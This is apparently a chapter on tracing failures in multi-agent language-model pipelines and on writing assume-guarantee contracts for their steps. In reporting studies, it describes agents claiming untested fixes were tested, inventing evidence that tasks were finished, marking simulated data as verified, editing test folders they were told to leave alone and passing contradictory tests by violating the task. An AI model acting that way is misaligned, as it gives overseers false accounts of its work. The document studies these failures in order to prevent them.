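Claude, a language model, did all of this annotation, with a separate instance reading each run in full. It had to cite a specific place in the log for every step it named, so readers can check its work, but no human annotators have traced the same runs. Wang and colleagues expect that a human check would change some of the labels for kinds of origin, which were the hardest part of the annotation.

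### Why human labels often point to a later step

The Who&When runs do have human labels of another sort. Three experts named the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the *decisive error*. Zhang and colleagues define this error by a thought experiment. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with one mistake corrected and every later action adjusted to fit. The mistake is decisive if

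Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In the sales report, that is the wrong rate in step 2, which is also the origin.

Wang and colleagues' error origin matched the experts' decisive step in only 40 of 88 runs. It came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. Where it came earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. In most of the 11 runs where it came later, the experts had picked a real error that the agents then repaired, and a different error caused the failure.

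The experts' instructions probably explain part of the gap. The experts had to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, and only then look for a step by that agent. If an orchestrator writes a false assumption into the plan and a web-browsing agent acts on it, an expert who blames the browsing agent can no longer choose the step where the assumption appeared.

The task is also hard. The experts spent 84 hours on 184 runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models did far worse. The best method found the decisive step in about one run in seven.

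Some failures were unrelated to the agent that experts had blamed. In 26 of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the orchestrator's loop. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The experts had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a simple text search, so this result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. To be useful, a log has to record the harness's actions as well as the agents'.

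Another common approach is to label the symptom. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. The researchers developed it from 150 runs and then applied it to more than 1,600.

These labels can separate good runs from bad ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found "incorrect verification" in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. But the label doesn't show where the error began. Wang and colleagues assigned it to 44 of their runs. The first error was a wrong decision in 16 of these, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. The verifier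 would have had to check something different in each group, such as the source of a fact or the wording of the original task.

A label can leave out details of a failure, as a run published with MAST shows. HyperAgent, a system with a planner and several specialized agents, was fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that made a slider block other controls. One agent ran a test script, which opened an interactive window and printed only a message about fonts. The agent noted that someone would have to operate the plot by hand, but its report concluded that the problem "has been resolved" and ended with the words "The above output is just an example". The planner accepted the report, declared the solution tested, and ended the run.

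The MAST labels for this run, "disobey role specification" and "information withholding", describe how the agents behaved. Tracing the handoff reveals a problem that is easier to fix: example output entered the report as if it were a test result, and the planner dropped the warning. A harness could prevent this by accepting the word "tested" only with a record of the test.

### When errors become visible

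*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examined 1,794 runs of single agents that write code. The runs covered 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a command line and automated tests check the result. They used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses, and 1,184 failed. Claude drafted the annotations, but two people reviewed every failed run and settled the labels.

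Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each failed run. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. *Lock-in*, the point after which the agent never recovered, came at about step 12. In runs that showed a visible sign of trouble, the first sign came at about step 16.

Within a run, the median gap in which an agent could recover was only one step, although these medians are five steps apart. There was no gap in 39% of failures, while in 239 runs it lasted more than ten steps. Lock-in is also judged in hindsight, so it means that no recovery followed but doesn't prove that recovery was impossible.

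In one run, GPT-5 was asked to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when it tried to add the finished pages to a repository that wasn't there. Printing the current folder right after step 2 would have exposed the mistake. Multi-agent systems have the same problem. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing them, reports that wrong runs often finished without any explicit error.

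Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to what they call *epistemic* causes, in which the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information that it needed. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment for 9.4%.

The closest categories in Wang and colleagues' study, misread observations and wrong decisions despite adequate information, add up to 53%. The two results are close for studies with different tasks and definitions, although a Claude model produced the annotations in one and the first drafts in the other.

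The two studies differ more on fabrication. Wang and colleagues found that it started 26% of failures. Zhao and colleagues also found it in 26% of failed runs, but 84% of it began at or after lock-in, so it mostly concealed failures that had already happened. Wang and colleagues count any invented fact or input, while Zhao and colleagues count invented evidence that the task is finished. The tasks also differ, since an agent answering a question can invent a fact and pass it on, whereas a command line often returns an error if an agent invents a file.

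### Differences between kinds of task

Neither study controlled task length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks to see where agents fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in all four domains and collected more than 3,100 runs.

Success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. On web tasks, it collapsed after very few added subtasks, and robot tasks became much harder with even the smallest extension. The drop came later on operating-system and database tasks. If the error rate were constant, the largest drop would come at the start, so either errors became more frequent as tasks grew or each extension added more work than the last.

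The domains aren't directly comparable, because an added subtask means something different in each. Wang, Bai and colleagues recommend lengthening operating-system and database tasks by inserting steps, such as one or two permission checks or two or three filters, but lengthening web and robot tasks by joining whole tasks together. If they followed their own advice, the domains that collapsed early also had the larger additions.

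They also used a language model to sort the failures by cause, after comparing its labels with a person's on 40 runs. It attributed 72.5% to problems that arise as the agent works, such as misunderstood instructions, bad plans and the accumulation of earlier mistakes, and the other 27.5% to limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. Planning errors were especially damaging because they often came early and spread to later actions. In a database example much like the sales report, an early table includes deleted records, which inflates the results of every later analysis that uses it.

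The shares are hard to compare with those of the coding study because a plan that rests on a false assumption could count as a planning error in HORIZON and as an epistemic error for Zhao and colleagues. But both studies, like Wang and colleagues' analysis of 95 traces, find that early mistakes cause much of the damage.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, and in 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Together, these 60 runs make up 88% of the 68. In one of them, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

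An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that it was in a loop. It changed its next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, and the loop then returned in a different form.

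These numbers are bleak partly because the sample contains only failures. If an agent had noticed the contradiction and corrected the error, the run would probably have succeeded and so would not be in the sample. The method also traces only faults that led to the failure, so it excludes any that agents fully repaired. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often agents recover.

The coding study is more informative here because it includes 610 successful runs. In 71% of them, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. This gap suggests that more error messages won't help much if agents ignore the ones they already receive. It doesn't show how many failures a better response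 would have prevented, because harder tasks may produce signals that are harder to interpret.

An agent can respond to an error and still fail because it has misdiagnosed the problem. In 24% of the failed coding runs, the agent mainly spent its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing, and these runs accounted for 39% of steps after lock-in. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with twelve for unsuccessful attempts, so a long repair is a reason to question the diagnosis.

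### Which controls would have reached the error

For every run, Wang and colleagues also recorded which controls would have seen the wrong state and been able to act on it. A run can count toward several controls. They then picked the most direct control for each run.

| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
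| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| Provenance: a recorded source for each stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

The judge comes first because it could, in principle, read everything the agents overlooked. A reviewer that sees only the finished text, like the one that approved the false Boeing figure, lacks this advantage. Provenance applies to fewer errors but is most often the most direct control, mainly because a rule against storing claims without a source would block fabrications. In the sales report, a check would need both provenance, to preserve the date of the exchange rate, and a task contract, to specify which date is right.

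Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error's origin is often only part of a recovery. It would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have started again with the same fault. In the other four, wrong information had already reached state that several agents shared.

All these figures are judgments about what a control *could* have done, and nobody re-ran the agents with the controls in place. A judge can have the evidence and still miss the error, as the agents did in 41 runs, so 74% is closer to an upper bound than to a prediction. The sample also contains no run in which an agent changed an outside system, so it provides no evidence on errors that end in a payment, an email to the board or a renamed account in a company directory.

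### A procedure for tracing a failed run

A designer can trace the failures of a chain with four tasks, the first of which has to begin before anything goes wrong.

1. Record the source of each claim while the chain runs. For every figure that a step hands on, the harness stores the file, tool result or earlier output it came from, along with any date that matters. The entry for Chicago would be "€11 million, from $11 million in the Chicago file, at the rate of 30 June". If the model supplied a figure without a source, the record should state that too.

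2. Mark the first state that deviates. Starting from the failure, compare each handoff with what the step had to deliver, and look for the earliest wrong output that came from a correct input. In a long chain, it is quicker to check the middle handoff first and then the middle of whichever half contains the change from right to wrong. Forty handoffs then take about six comparisons, provided that the error persists once it has entered.

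3. List the steps that read the wrong state. In the sales report these are steps 3, 4 and 5, which used the wrong amounts directly or through a later result. The list should include stored copies. If the agent saved the converted figures for next quarter's comparison, correcting the report alone would leave the error in place.

4. Note what contradicted the error, and what happened to that evidence. Here it is the company's rule about closing rates and the date of the rate in the file. If step 3 received both and ignored them, the chain needs a check that compares them. If step 2 never passed on the date, the handoff has to include it.

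After tracing a few dozen failures, the designer can count how many began at each step. Tracing some successful runs too is worth the extra work because it shows which errors agents repair. An error that they nearly always repair needs fewer safeguards than a rarer one that they never notice.

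## Splitting a goal into step contracts that add up

The designer has to split the goal into one contract per step, stating what that step must deliver, so that the chain reaches the goal whenever every step meets its contract. Suppose the goal is to send the board a correct sales report, and the designer knows that errors enter at the currency conversion. The goal doesn't specify exchange rates or a file layout, so the designer has to decide what the conversion must deliver and check that it is enough for the steps that follow.

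*The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) traces the idea to a three-page document that Alan Turing wrote in 1949. Turing suggested that a programmer write down definite assertions that someone can check one at a time, and "from which the correctness of the whole programme easily follows". Correctness follows only under certain conditions, which we can state exactly with a little set theory.

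### Contracts as sets of runs

A *behavior* is a complete record of one conceivable run, from the files the offices sent to the email the board received. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) builds the theory from sets of behaviors. A *property* is the set of behaviors that pass some test, such as all runs in which the total is right. A component is the set of behaviors it allows. The merging step controls how the merged table relates to the files it receives but doesn't affect the wording of the email, so its set includes runs with every possible email. When two components work together, only behaviors that both allow can occur, so the combined system is the intersection of their sets.

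A contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are both properties. A component M meets the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

Every behavior that M allows and that satisfies A also satisfies G. For example, for the merging step, we can record only whether the amounts it receives are right and whether the total it delivers is right.

| Case | Amounts received | Total delivered | Satisfies A | Satisfies G | Contract allows it |
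|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | No | No | Yes |

The contract rules out only case 2. We can replace G with "G or not A", written G ∪ ¬A, which contains cases 1, 3 and 4. This replacement, called *saturation*, doesn't change which components are acceptable, because a component meets the original contract exactly when all its behaviors are in G ∪ ¬A.

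Saturation makes contracts comparable. Suppose one contract for the merging step assumes amounts in euros and guarantees a total in euros. A second makes the same assumption but guarantees a total in the same currency as the amounts. The two guarantees differ as written, but they require the same thing whenever the assumption holds, so they are identical after saturation.

Cases 3 and 4 mean that a step may do anything when its assumption fails. If step 6 *assumes* that the report is finished, then emailing the board half a report doesn't break its contract. It is safer to put the condition inside the guarantee, so that step 6 must send the report if it is finished and send nothing otherwise. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies these contracts to an agent's sequence of tool calls and gives a similar example about refunds. The assumption is that a policy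 service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorized limit. A refund request belongs inside the guarantee, where it triggers an obligation during the run.

If a contract's assumption is impossible, every component meets the contract and no run can test it. *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires that at least one behavior satisfy the assumption and at least one satisfy the saturated guarantee. A designer can check both conditions before comparing contracts.

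### Replacing and combining steps

One saturated contract *refines* another if its assumption is the same or broader and its guarantee is the same or narrower:

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′

For example, suppose a conversion step accepts only dollars and euros and delivers only the amounts. A step that accepts any currency and also records the date of the exchange rate refines it. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) formalized the theory of Benveniste and colleagues in the proof assistant Coq. They proved that this definition matches what an engineer would want from a replacement: every component that meets the refined contract also meets the original and works in every environment the original accepted. If a new model meets a refined contract for step 2, no other contract in the chain needs rechecking. A new merging step that rounds its totals to the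 nearest million isn't a refinement, and it could distort the growth rates.

*Composition* gives the contract of two steps together. For saturated contracts, it is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The joint guarantee is that both guarantees hold. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) proves this sound in one line. If all of M₁'s behaviors lie in G₁ and all of M₂'s lie in G₂, then any behavior that both M₁ and M₂ allow lies in both G₁ and G₂.

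The joint assumption can be weaker than A₁ ∩ A₂, which would require the surroundings to satisfy both steps' assumptions. This is because each step is part of the other's surroundings and may already supply what the other needs. Suppose the conversion assumes nothing and guarantees right amounts, which are cases 1 and 2 in the table. The merging step assumes right amounts, so A₁ ∩ A₂ is also cases 1 and 2. Using that as the joint assumption would require someone outside the chain to make sure the amounts are right, although the conversion already does that.

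The last clause removes this requirement. Only case 1 is in both saturated guarantees, so the joint guarantee fails in cases 2, 3 and 4. Adding these to cases 1 and 2 gives all four, so the pair assumes nothing. The addition is legitimate because the joint guarantee fails only if the conversion or the merging step has broken its own contract, which the surroundings don't have to prevent.

We can also derive the formula from what the surroundings E must satisfy. E together with either step must satisfy the other step's assumption. Since each step might allow everything in its saturated guarantee, the requirements are E ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂ and E ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁. The largest E that meets both is (A₂ ∪ ¬G₁) ∩ (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂), which for saturated contracts equals the joint assumption above. Incer and colleagues credit the underlying principle to Abadi and Lamport's *Composing Specifications* (1993).

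Once a designer has composed two steps, the pair can serve as a single step in a larger chain. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines the tool modules of AI agents this way, and each combination has its own conditions to check. If a payment provider later changes its access policy, the designer can use the record of those checks to find every contract whose proof depends on that policy.

A step can also have several contracts, such as one for correctness and one for speed. Their *conjunction* requires each guarantee whenever its own assumption holds, so the conversion would have to report back within ten minutes even if the sales files were damaged. *Merging* the contracts (not the files) is weaker, because it requires both guarantees only when both assumptions hold.

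### The rule for a chain without loops

Suppose a chain has n steps with contracts (A₁, G₁) to (Aₙ, Gₙ), and that

1. the task's input satisfies A₁,
2. every step meets its contract, and
3. at every handoff, the guarantee Gᵢ implies the next assumption Aᵢ₊₁.

Then the final guarantee Gₙ holds.

The proof starts with A₁, which holds by the first condition. Step 1 meets its contract, so G₁ holds. G₁ implies A₂, and step 2 meets its contract, so G₂ holds. Repeating this argument for each later step shows that Gₙ holds. The rule uses the guarantees as the designer originally wrote them rather than their saturated forms, because a saturated guarantee also includes every run in which the assumption failed, and such a run usually doesn't satisfy the next assumption.

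Now suppose that G₂ does not imply A₃. The proof still establishes G₁ and G₂, but it can't establish A₃. Without A₃, the contract for step 3 permits any output, so the proof establishes nothing about steps 4, 5 and 6, even if their contracts fit together. The board can then receive a wrong report even though every step met its contract.

Abadi and Lamport state the rule for Hoare triples and also require the last step's guarantee to imply the goal. Designers can easily overlook this condition because no later step would fail if it were violated.

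In most real chains, a step needs more than its predecessor's guarantee. Step 5, for example, uses totals from step 3 as well as growth rates from step 4. The third condition then requires each assumption to follow from the task's stated conditions together with the guarantees of all earlier steps. The proof is the same, except that it accumulates the guarantees and can use all of them to establish the goal.

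If a language model meets a contract only some of the time, the rule applies to the runs in which every step meets its contract. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore gives the chance of a correct report only if the contracts fit together.

### Six contracts for the sales report

The task depends on three conditions that no step can bring about: the offices have filed their final sales for both quarters, the closing exchange rates are public, and the board's address list is current. The designer might then write these contracts.

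| Step | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect | The offices have filed their final sales for both quarters | Every sale is in the files, with one row per line item that gives the office, invoice number, line number, quarter, amount and currency |
| 2. Convert | Every row gives a quarter, an amount and a currency, and the closing rates are public | The same rows, with amounts in euros at the closing rate of their quarter, and the date of that rate |
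| 3. Merge | One row per invoice, except where an office filed a sale twice, with the full amount in euros at the closing rate | Totals for each office and the company in each quarter, counting every sale once |
| 4. Compute growth | Totals for both quarters that count every sale once | The percentage change in each total, correct to one decimal place |
| 5. Draft | Correct totals and percentage changes | A finished report in which every figure matches step 3 or 4 and every statement about sales follows from the figures |
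| 6. Email | The board's address list is current | If the report is finished, each board member receives it once, and otherwise nobody receives anything |

Step 1 supplies the quarter and currency that step 2 needs, and step 2 supplies the amounts in euros that step 3 needs. But step 3 also assumes one row per *invoice*, while step 1 guarantees one row per *line item* and step 2 keeps that row structure.

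Suppose an invoice for €90,000 has three lines, of €50,000, €30,000 and €10,000. Step 3 finds three rows with the same invoice number and deletes two as duplicates. If it keeps the first, the company's total is €40,000 too low. Neither a test of step 1 nor a test of step 3 on files with one row per invoice would reveal this error. The designer can find it before any agent runs by reading two cells of a table.

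In the run with the wrong exchange rate, step 2 broke its contract. That violates the second condition of the chain rule, and it may happen on one run and not the next. The mismatch in the rows violates the third condition and can damage any report that includes an invoice with several lines.

The designer could change step 1 to add up the lines of each invoice, but any other user of the line items would lose them. Step 3 could instead treat two rows as duplicates only if both the invoice number and the line number match. If step 3 still accepts files with one row per invoice, its new contract refines the old one, and the rest of the chain can stay as it is. The designer could also leave all six steps alone and insert a new one.

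### The contract of a missing step

To find out what a new step must do, the designer can use the *quotient*. Let (A, G) be the contract for the whole task and (A′, G′) the contract of the steps that already exist. The missing step's contract is

assumption: A ∩ G′

guarantee: (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)

The missing step may rely on the task's own conditions and on everything the existing steps guarantee. It must deliver the goal and supply whatever the existing steps assume. This guarantee is saturated, meaning it only has to hold when the step's own assumptions do. Incer and colleagues define the quotient as the least demanding contract that completes the system, so a step that meets any refinement of it will also work.

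In the sales report, the new step would go between steps 2 and 3. It may assume rows in euros, one per line item, and it must deliver one row per invoice with the full amount. It must also count each line only once per invoice. If an office filed a sale twice and the new step added the copies together, the amount would double, and step 3 would have no duplicate left to find.

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that calculates compositions and quotients. In one example, a system must accept an input i of at most 1 and deliver at most 2i + 1. An existing part accepts inputs up to 2 and delivers an output o of at most 2i. The tool calculates that the missing part may assume o is at most 2 and must deliver at most o + 1.

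The exact formulas quickly produce contracts that are too long to read and full of variables the step has no access to. Pacti therefore rewrites its results using only the component's inputs and outputs, even if this makes a missing part's contract a little stricter than necessary. The version in the paper handles only linear inequalities, which can express deadlines, budgets and counts but not a requirement like "every statement follows from the figures".

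Composing contracts in Pacti can also reveal that components are incompatible. If one buffer accepts values up to 2 and passes them to another that accepts only values up to 1, Pacti reports that the pair accepts values up to 1, because the second buffer's limit becomes a limit on the system's input. Similarly, the combined contract for steps 1 to 3 of the sales report would assume that every invoice has only one line. Nobody intended that, and checking a few invoices would show it is false. The Complex Engineering Systems Laboratory at the University of Michigan lists diagnosing such incompatibilities among Pacti's uses.

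The quotient can also set a target for a component that learned its behavior from data. In one of the Pacti paper's case studies, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk, and a vision model must recognize whether a pedestrian is there. The researchers used a safety requirement for the whole car and a contract for its controllers to calculate how reliable the vision model had to be. It must recognize about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1, on a scale from 1 to 10, but only about 70% at a distance of 5. Only testing can show whether a particular model meets these targets.

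Sometimes nobody can build the missing step. Mallozzi and colleagues planned missions for a robot that patrols a shop and greets customers, using a library of ready-made abilities. When the library couldn't cover a mission, their method either searched other libraries for the missing part or weakened the mission until the available abilities were enough. The company could likewise omit from its report whatever its steps can't reliably produce.

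### Steps that depend on each other

The chain rule requires that work only move forward. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) show how important this is in networks of controlled systems, such as connected water tanks. They prove that local contracts add up to the global one exactly when each guarantee implies the neighbors' assumptions and the dependencies contain no loop.

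The proof works backward from a failure. Suppose that one part's assumption fails. The links hold, so a neighbor must have broken its guarantee. That neighbor met its contract, so its own assumption must have failed, which means one of its neighbors broke a guarantee too. Without a loop, this chain ends at a part that depends on no other part. That part has no assumption that could fail, so it must have kept its guarantee, and the first assumption can't have failed after all. In a loop, the chain can repeat forever without reaching this contradiction.

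Suppose the drafting agent in step 5 can send figures back to the analyst agent in step 4, and both can edit the merged table. Each agent's contract guarantees that it will never alter the table, assuming the other doesn't. If both alter it, neither has broken its contract, because both assumptions are false.

These contracts apply to a whole run at once. Abadi and Lamport point out in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) that an agent can therefore break its guarantee first and be excused only because the other agent later breaks the first agent's assumption. They instead require each guarantee to stay true at least one moment longer than its assumption. Circular reasoning then works by induction over time. At the start, neither agent has altered the table. If neither has altered it so far, both assumptions have held so far, so both agents must leave it alone for one more moment. Therefore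 neither ever alters it.

This argument works only if there is a first moment at which something goes wrong. "The table never changes" is a *safety property*, so if it fails, it fails at a particular instant. "The report is eventually finished" is a *liveness property*, and an agent that is still waiting has not broken it at any instant. Abadi and Lamport illustrate the difference with two processes that both start at 0 and keep copying each other's value. Each stays at 0 as long as the other does, so both stay at 0. Each would also eventually reach 1 if the other did, but neither ever does.

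Agents can get stuck in the same way. The analyst promises final figures once the draft is finished, and the drafter promises a finished draft once the figures are final. Keeping either promise would satisfy the other agent's assumption, but both agents can wait forever without breaking their promises.

One remedy is to set deadlines. "The figures arrive by 10:00" is a safety property, because if they haven't arrived by then, it has definitely been violated. If each agent must deliver by 10:00 unless the other has *already* missed its deadline, neither has an excuse for waiting past that time. The main theorem in Abadi and Lamport's 1993 paper similarly allows circular reasoning, even for guarantees that something "eventually" happens, provided the assumptions are safety properties and some technical conditions hold.

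McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, showed how to prove promises that something will eventually happen, even when those promises depend on each other. His example is a processor in which any instruction may need the result of another. To prove that an instruction eventually receives its inputs, he assumes only that instructions that entered the processor *earlier* eventually produce their results. Every loop of dependencies must contain at least one assumption limited to earlier points in this way.

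For the two agents, this means numbering the rounds. The analyst produces the first figures without a draft, and in every later round works from the previous round's draft. The drafter works from the current round's figures. By induction, every round finishes. The proof doesn't show that the agents stop sending corrections, so the harness also needs a limit on the number of rounds.

Rushby's *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (2001) gives a machine-checked proof of the rule for two components. It also describes a real system whose design depends on such a loop, the Time-Triggered Architecture for safety-critical electronics. To synchronize their clocks, the computers need to know which of them are working, and to know that, they need synchronized clocks. The dependence is no longer circular once each round depends only on the round before.

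### Facts that change after the handoff

A guarantee that holds at the handoff may no longer hold when the next step uses it. Suppose the merged table is part of the company's live sales ledger, which a bookkeeping agent also edits. Step 3 reports third-quarter sales of €30 million. Before step 4 reads the ledger, the bookkeeping agent enters a €200,000 refund for September. Step 4 then works with a total of €29.8 million instead of the €30 million step 3 reported, even though both agents did their jobs.

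Jones's rely-conditions deal with such interference by specifying which changes by others a step can tolerate, in terms of the state before and after each change. Step 4 might rely on third-quarter rows staying the same, while allowing new rows for October. "Third-quarter sales are €30 million" remains true under every change the condition permits, so verifiers call it *stable*. "The ledger has 4,120 rows" is not stable, because the first October sale would make it false.

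A handoff through shared memory therefore needs two more checks. The fact being handed on must stay true under any change the next step's rely-condition permits, and every other agent with access must guarantee to make only those changes. Wang and colleagues' proposed rule against editing the company directory is such a guarantee, and it would have stopped an agent from renaming itself "Alex Turner".

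This problem can occur within a single line of code. *Handling expression evaluation under interference* (2024) notes that a computer may read the variables in an assignment one after another, so another program can change one of them between reads. An agent may act on a file hours after reading it, which leaves more time for the file to change.

A rely-condition can allow some changes. Abadi and Lamport describe two processes that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. The first process reads b and then subtracts it from a, which would be unsafe if b changed in between. But the first process subtracts only when a is larger than b, and the second changes b only when b is larger than a. So the first process needs to rely only on b staying the same while a is larger.

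If nobody can guarantee that the ledger won't change, step 3 can pass on a private copy. No one else can change the copy, but it may be out of date before the email goes out, so the guarantee should give the copy's date, as in "third-quarter sales as recorded on 5 October".

### Broken contracts, missing clauses and wrong goals

The theory assumes the second condition of the chain rule, that every step meets its contract, much like the axiom in *Lean4Agent*. Evidence for that condition has to come from tests and checks at the handoffs. Some guarantees are also hard to write as a precise set of behaviors, and "every statement follows from the figures" is already borderline.

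Comparing contracts also can't reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down. Step 3 matches records by invoice number, so it works only if no two offices use the same number. If Chicago and Lyon each have an invoice 1041, step 3 deletes one of them. The table of contracts doesn't include this assumption, and every link could hold without it. According to a systems engineering text that Incer Romeo quotes, almost all integration failures occur at interfaces, mainly because specifications are incomplete, inconsistent or misunderstood. Comparing contracts catches the inconsistent specifications. To catch the others, someone who knows the offices' files has to read the contracts and ask what is missing.

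The goal can also be wrong. Under the company's closing-rate rule, sales were flat. But companies that want to exclude the effect of currency movements convert both quarters at the same rate. At the June rate, that method shows growth of 3.3%, led by Chicago, which is what the faulty run reported. The company has to decide which report it wants before anyone writes a contract for step 2.

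## Writing contracts for steps done by a language model

The contract for step 4 of the sales report guarantees the percentage change in each total. It doesn't cover an office that opened in July and has no second-quarter sales. A conventional program would divide by zero and stop, but a language model may well fill the gap with something plausible. Contracts for a model's steps therefore have to cover cases that a programmer could leave out because the program would crash.

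### Working backward from the next step

Contracts are easiest to write by starting with the step that receives the output. Step 5 drafts the report from step 4's output, so the designer starts with what step 5 reads and works back to what step 4 must deliver.

1. Write the next step's assumption. Step 5 assumes a percentage change from the second quarter to the third for each office and for the company, along with the totals behind it.

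2. Write a guarantee that implies this assumption. If a total was a euros in the second quarter and b euros in the third, step 4 delivers 100 × (b − a) / a, rounded to one decimal place. If a is zero, it delivers the words "no comparison", and step 5's assumption has to allow for that entry.

3. State what the step must leave unchanged. Step 4 may create one new file, but it may not edit the merged table. Otherwise an agent could "correct" a total that looked odd, and its percentages would agree perfectly with the altered table. The clause should name files and folders. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) records a coding agent that created a new file among the tests despite an instruction to leave them alone.

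4. State how fresh each fact must be. The totals come from the ledger as of 5 October, and the exchange rates must be those of 30 June for the second quarter and 30 September for the third.

5. Require a source for every claim. Each percentage names its two totals, and each total names its files and the date of its exchange rate.

6. Give the step a way to report that it couldn't do the work. Step 4 may return "not done" with a reason, and the harness then holds back step 5. The harness treats an empty or unreadable reply the same way.

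Items 4 and 5 together would have stopped the faulty run before step 4. But if step 2 had used the June rate and labeled it 30 September, they would have missed the error, and the harness would have had to look up the rate itself to catch it.

There is good evidence for the last item, letting the agent stop and flag a problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written task, so an agent could pass only by violating the task. On one set of realistic software problems, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. When agents could stop and flag the problem for a person, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

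Working backward from step 6 gives only part of step 5's guarantee. Step 6 assumes only that the report is finished, and almost any text could meet that condition. The rest of the guarantee has to come from the goal of giving the board a correct report.

### Asking, checking and preventing

A clause has little effect unless something enforces it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance. A *prompt-only* constraint is a request to the model that nobody verifies. For a *code-checked* constraint, the program tests the model's reply and rejects or repairs a bad one. The model can't break a *capability-bound* constraint because it lacks the means. To protect the merged table, for example, the designer could tell the agent not to edit it, compare the table before and after the step, or give the agent read-only access.

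The researchers examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex and Gemini CLI, call a language model. They were looking for missing constraints, which leave no trace in the code. One AI agent therefore described what each call had to achieve, and a second, which saw only that description, listed the constraints the call needed. A third agent extracted the constraints in the code, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked either all the results or a sample at each stage.

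Programs fully met only 37% of the 2,699 constraints they needed.

| Result | Share of needed constraints |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | 37% |
| Partial: covers only some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Missing | 15% |
| Conflicting: the program permits what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| Misplaced: comes too late or at too weak a level | 4% |

Of the constraints that programs did contain, 22% were prompt-only. The share was 67% among constraints that belonged to the request itself, such as instructions and output formats. Of the prompt-only constraints, 268 concerned only form, such as the maximum length of a list, and code could easily have checked them. When a constraint called for withholding a capability, programs did so 25% of the time and relied on a code check instead another 40% of the time.

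In 82% of the places where code called a language model, it checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% satisfied every constraint they needed. Weng and colleagues call this gap their central result. The 5.3% is less surprising given that a typical call needs about four constraints. If each had an independent 37% chance of being satisfied, only about 2% of calls would satisfy all four.

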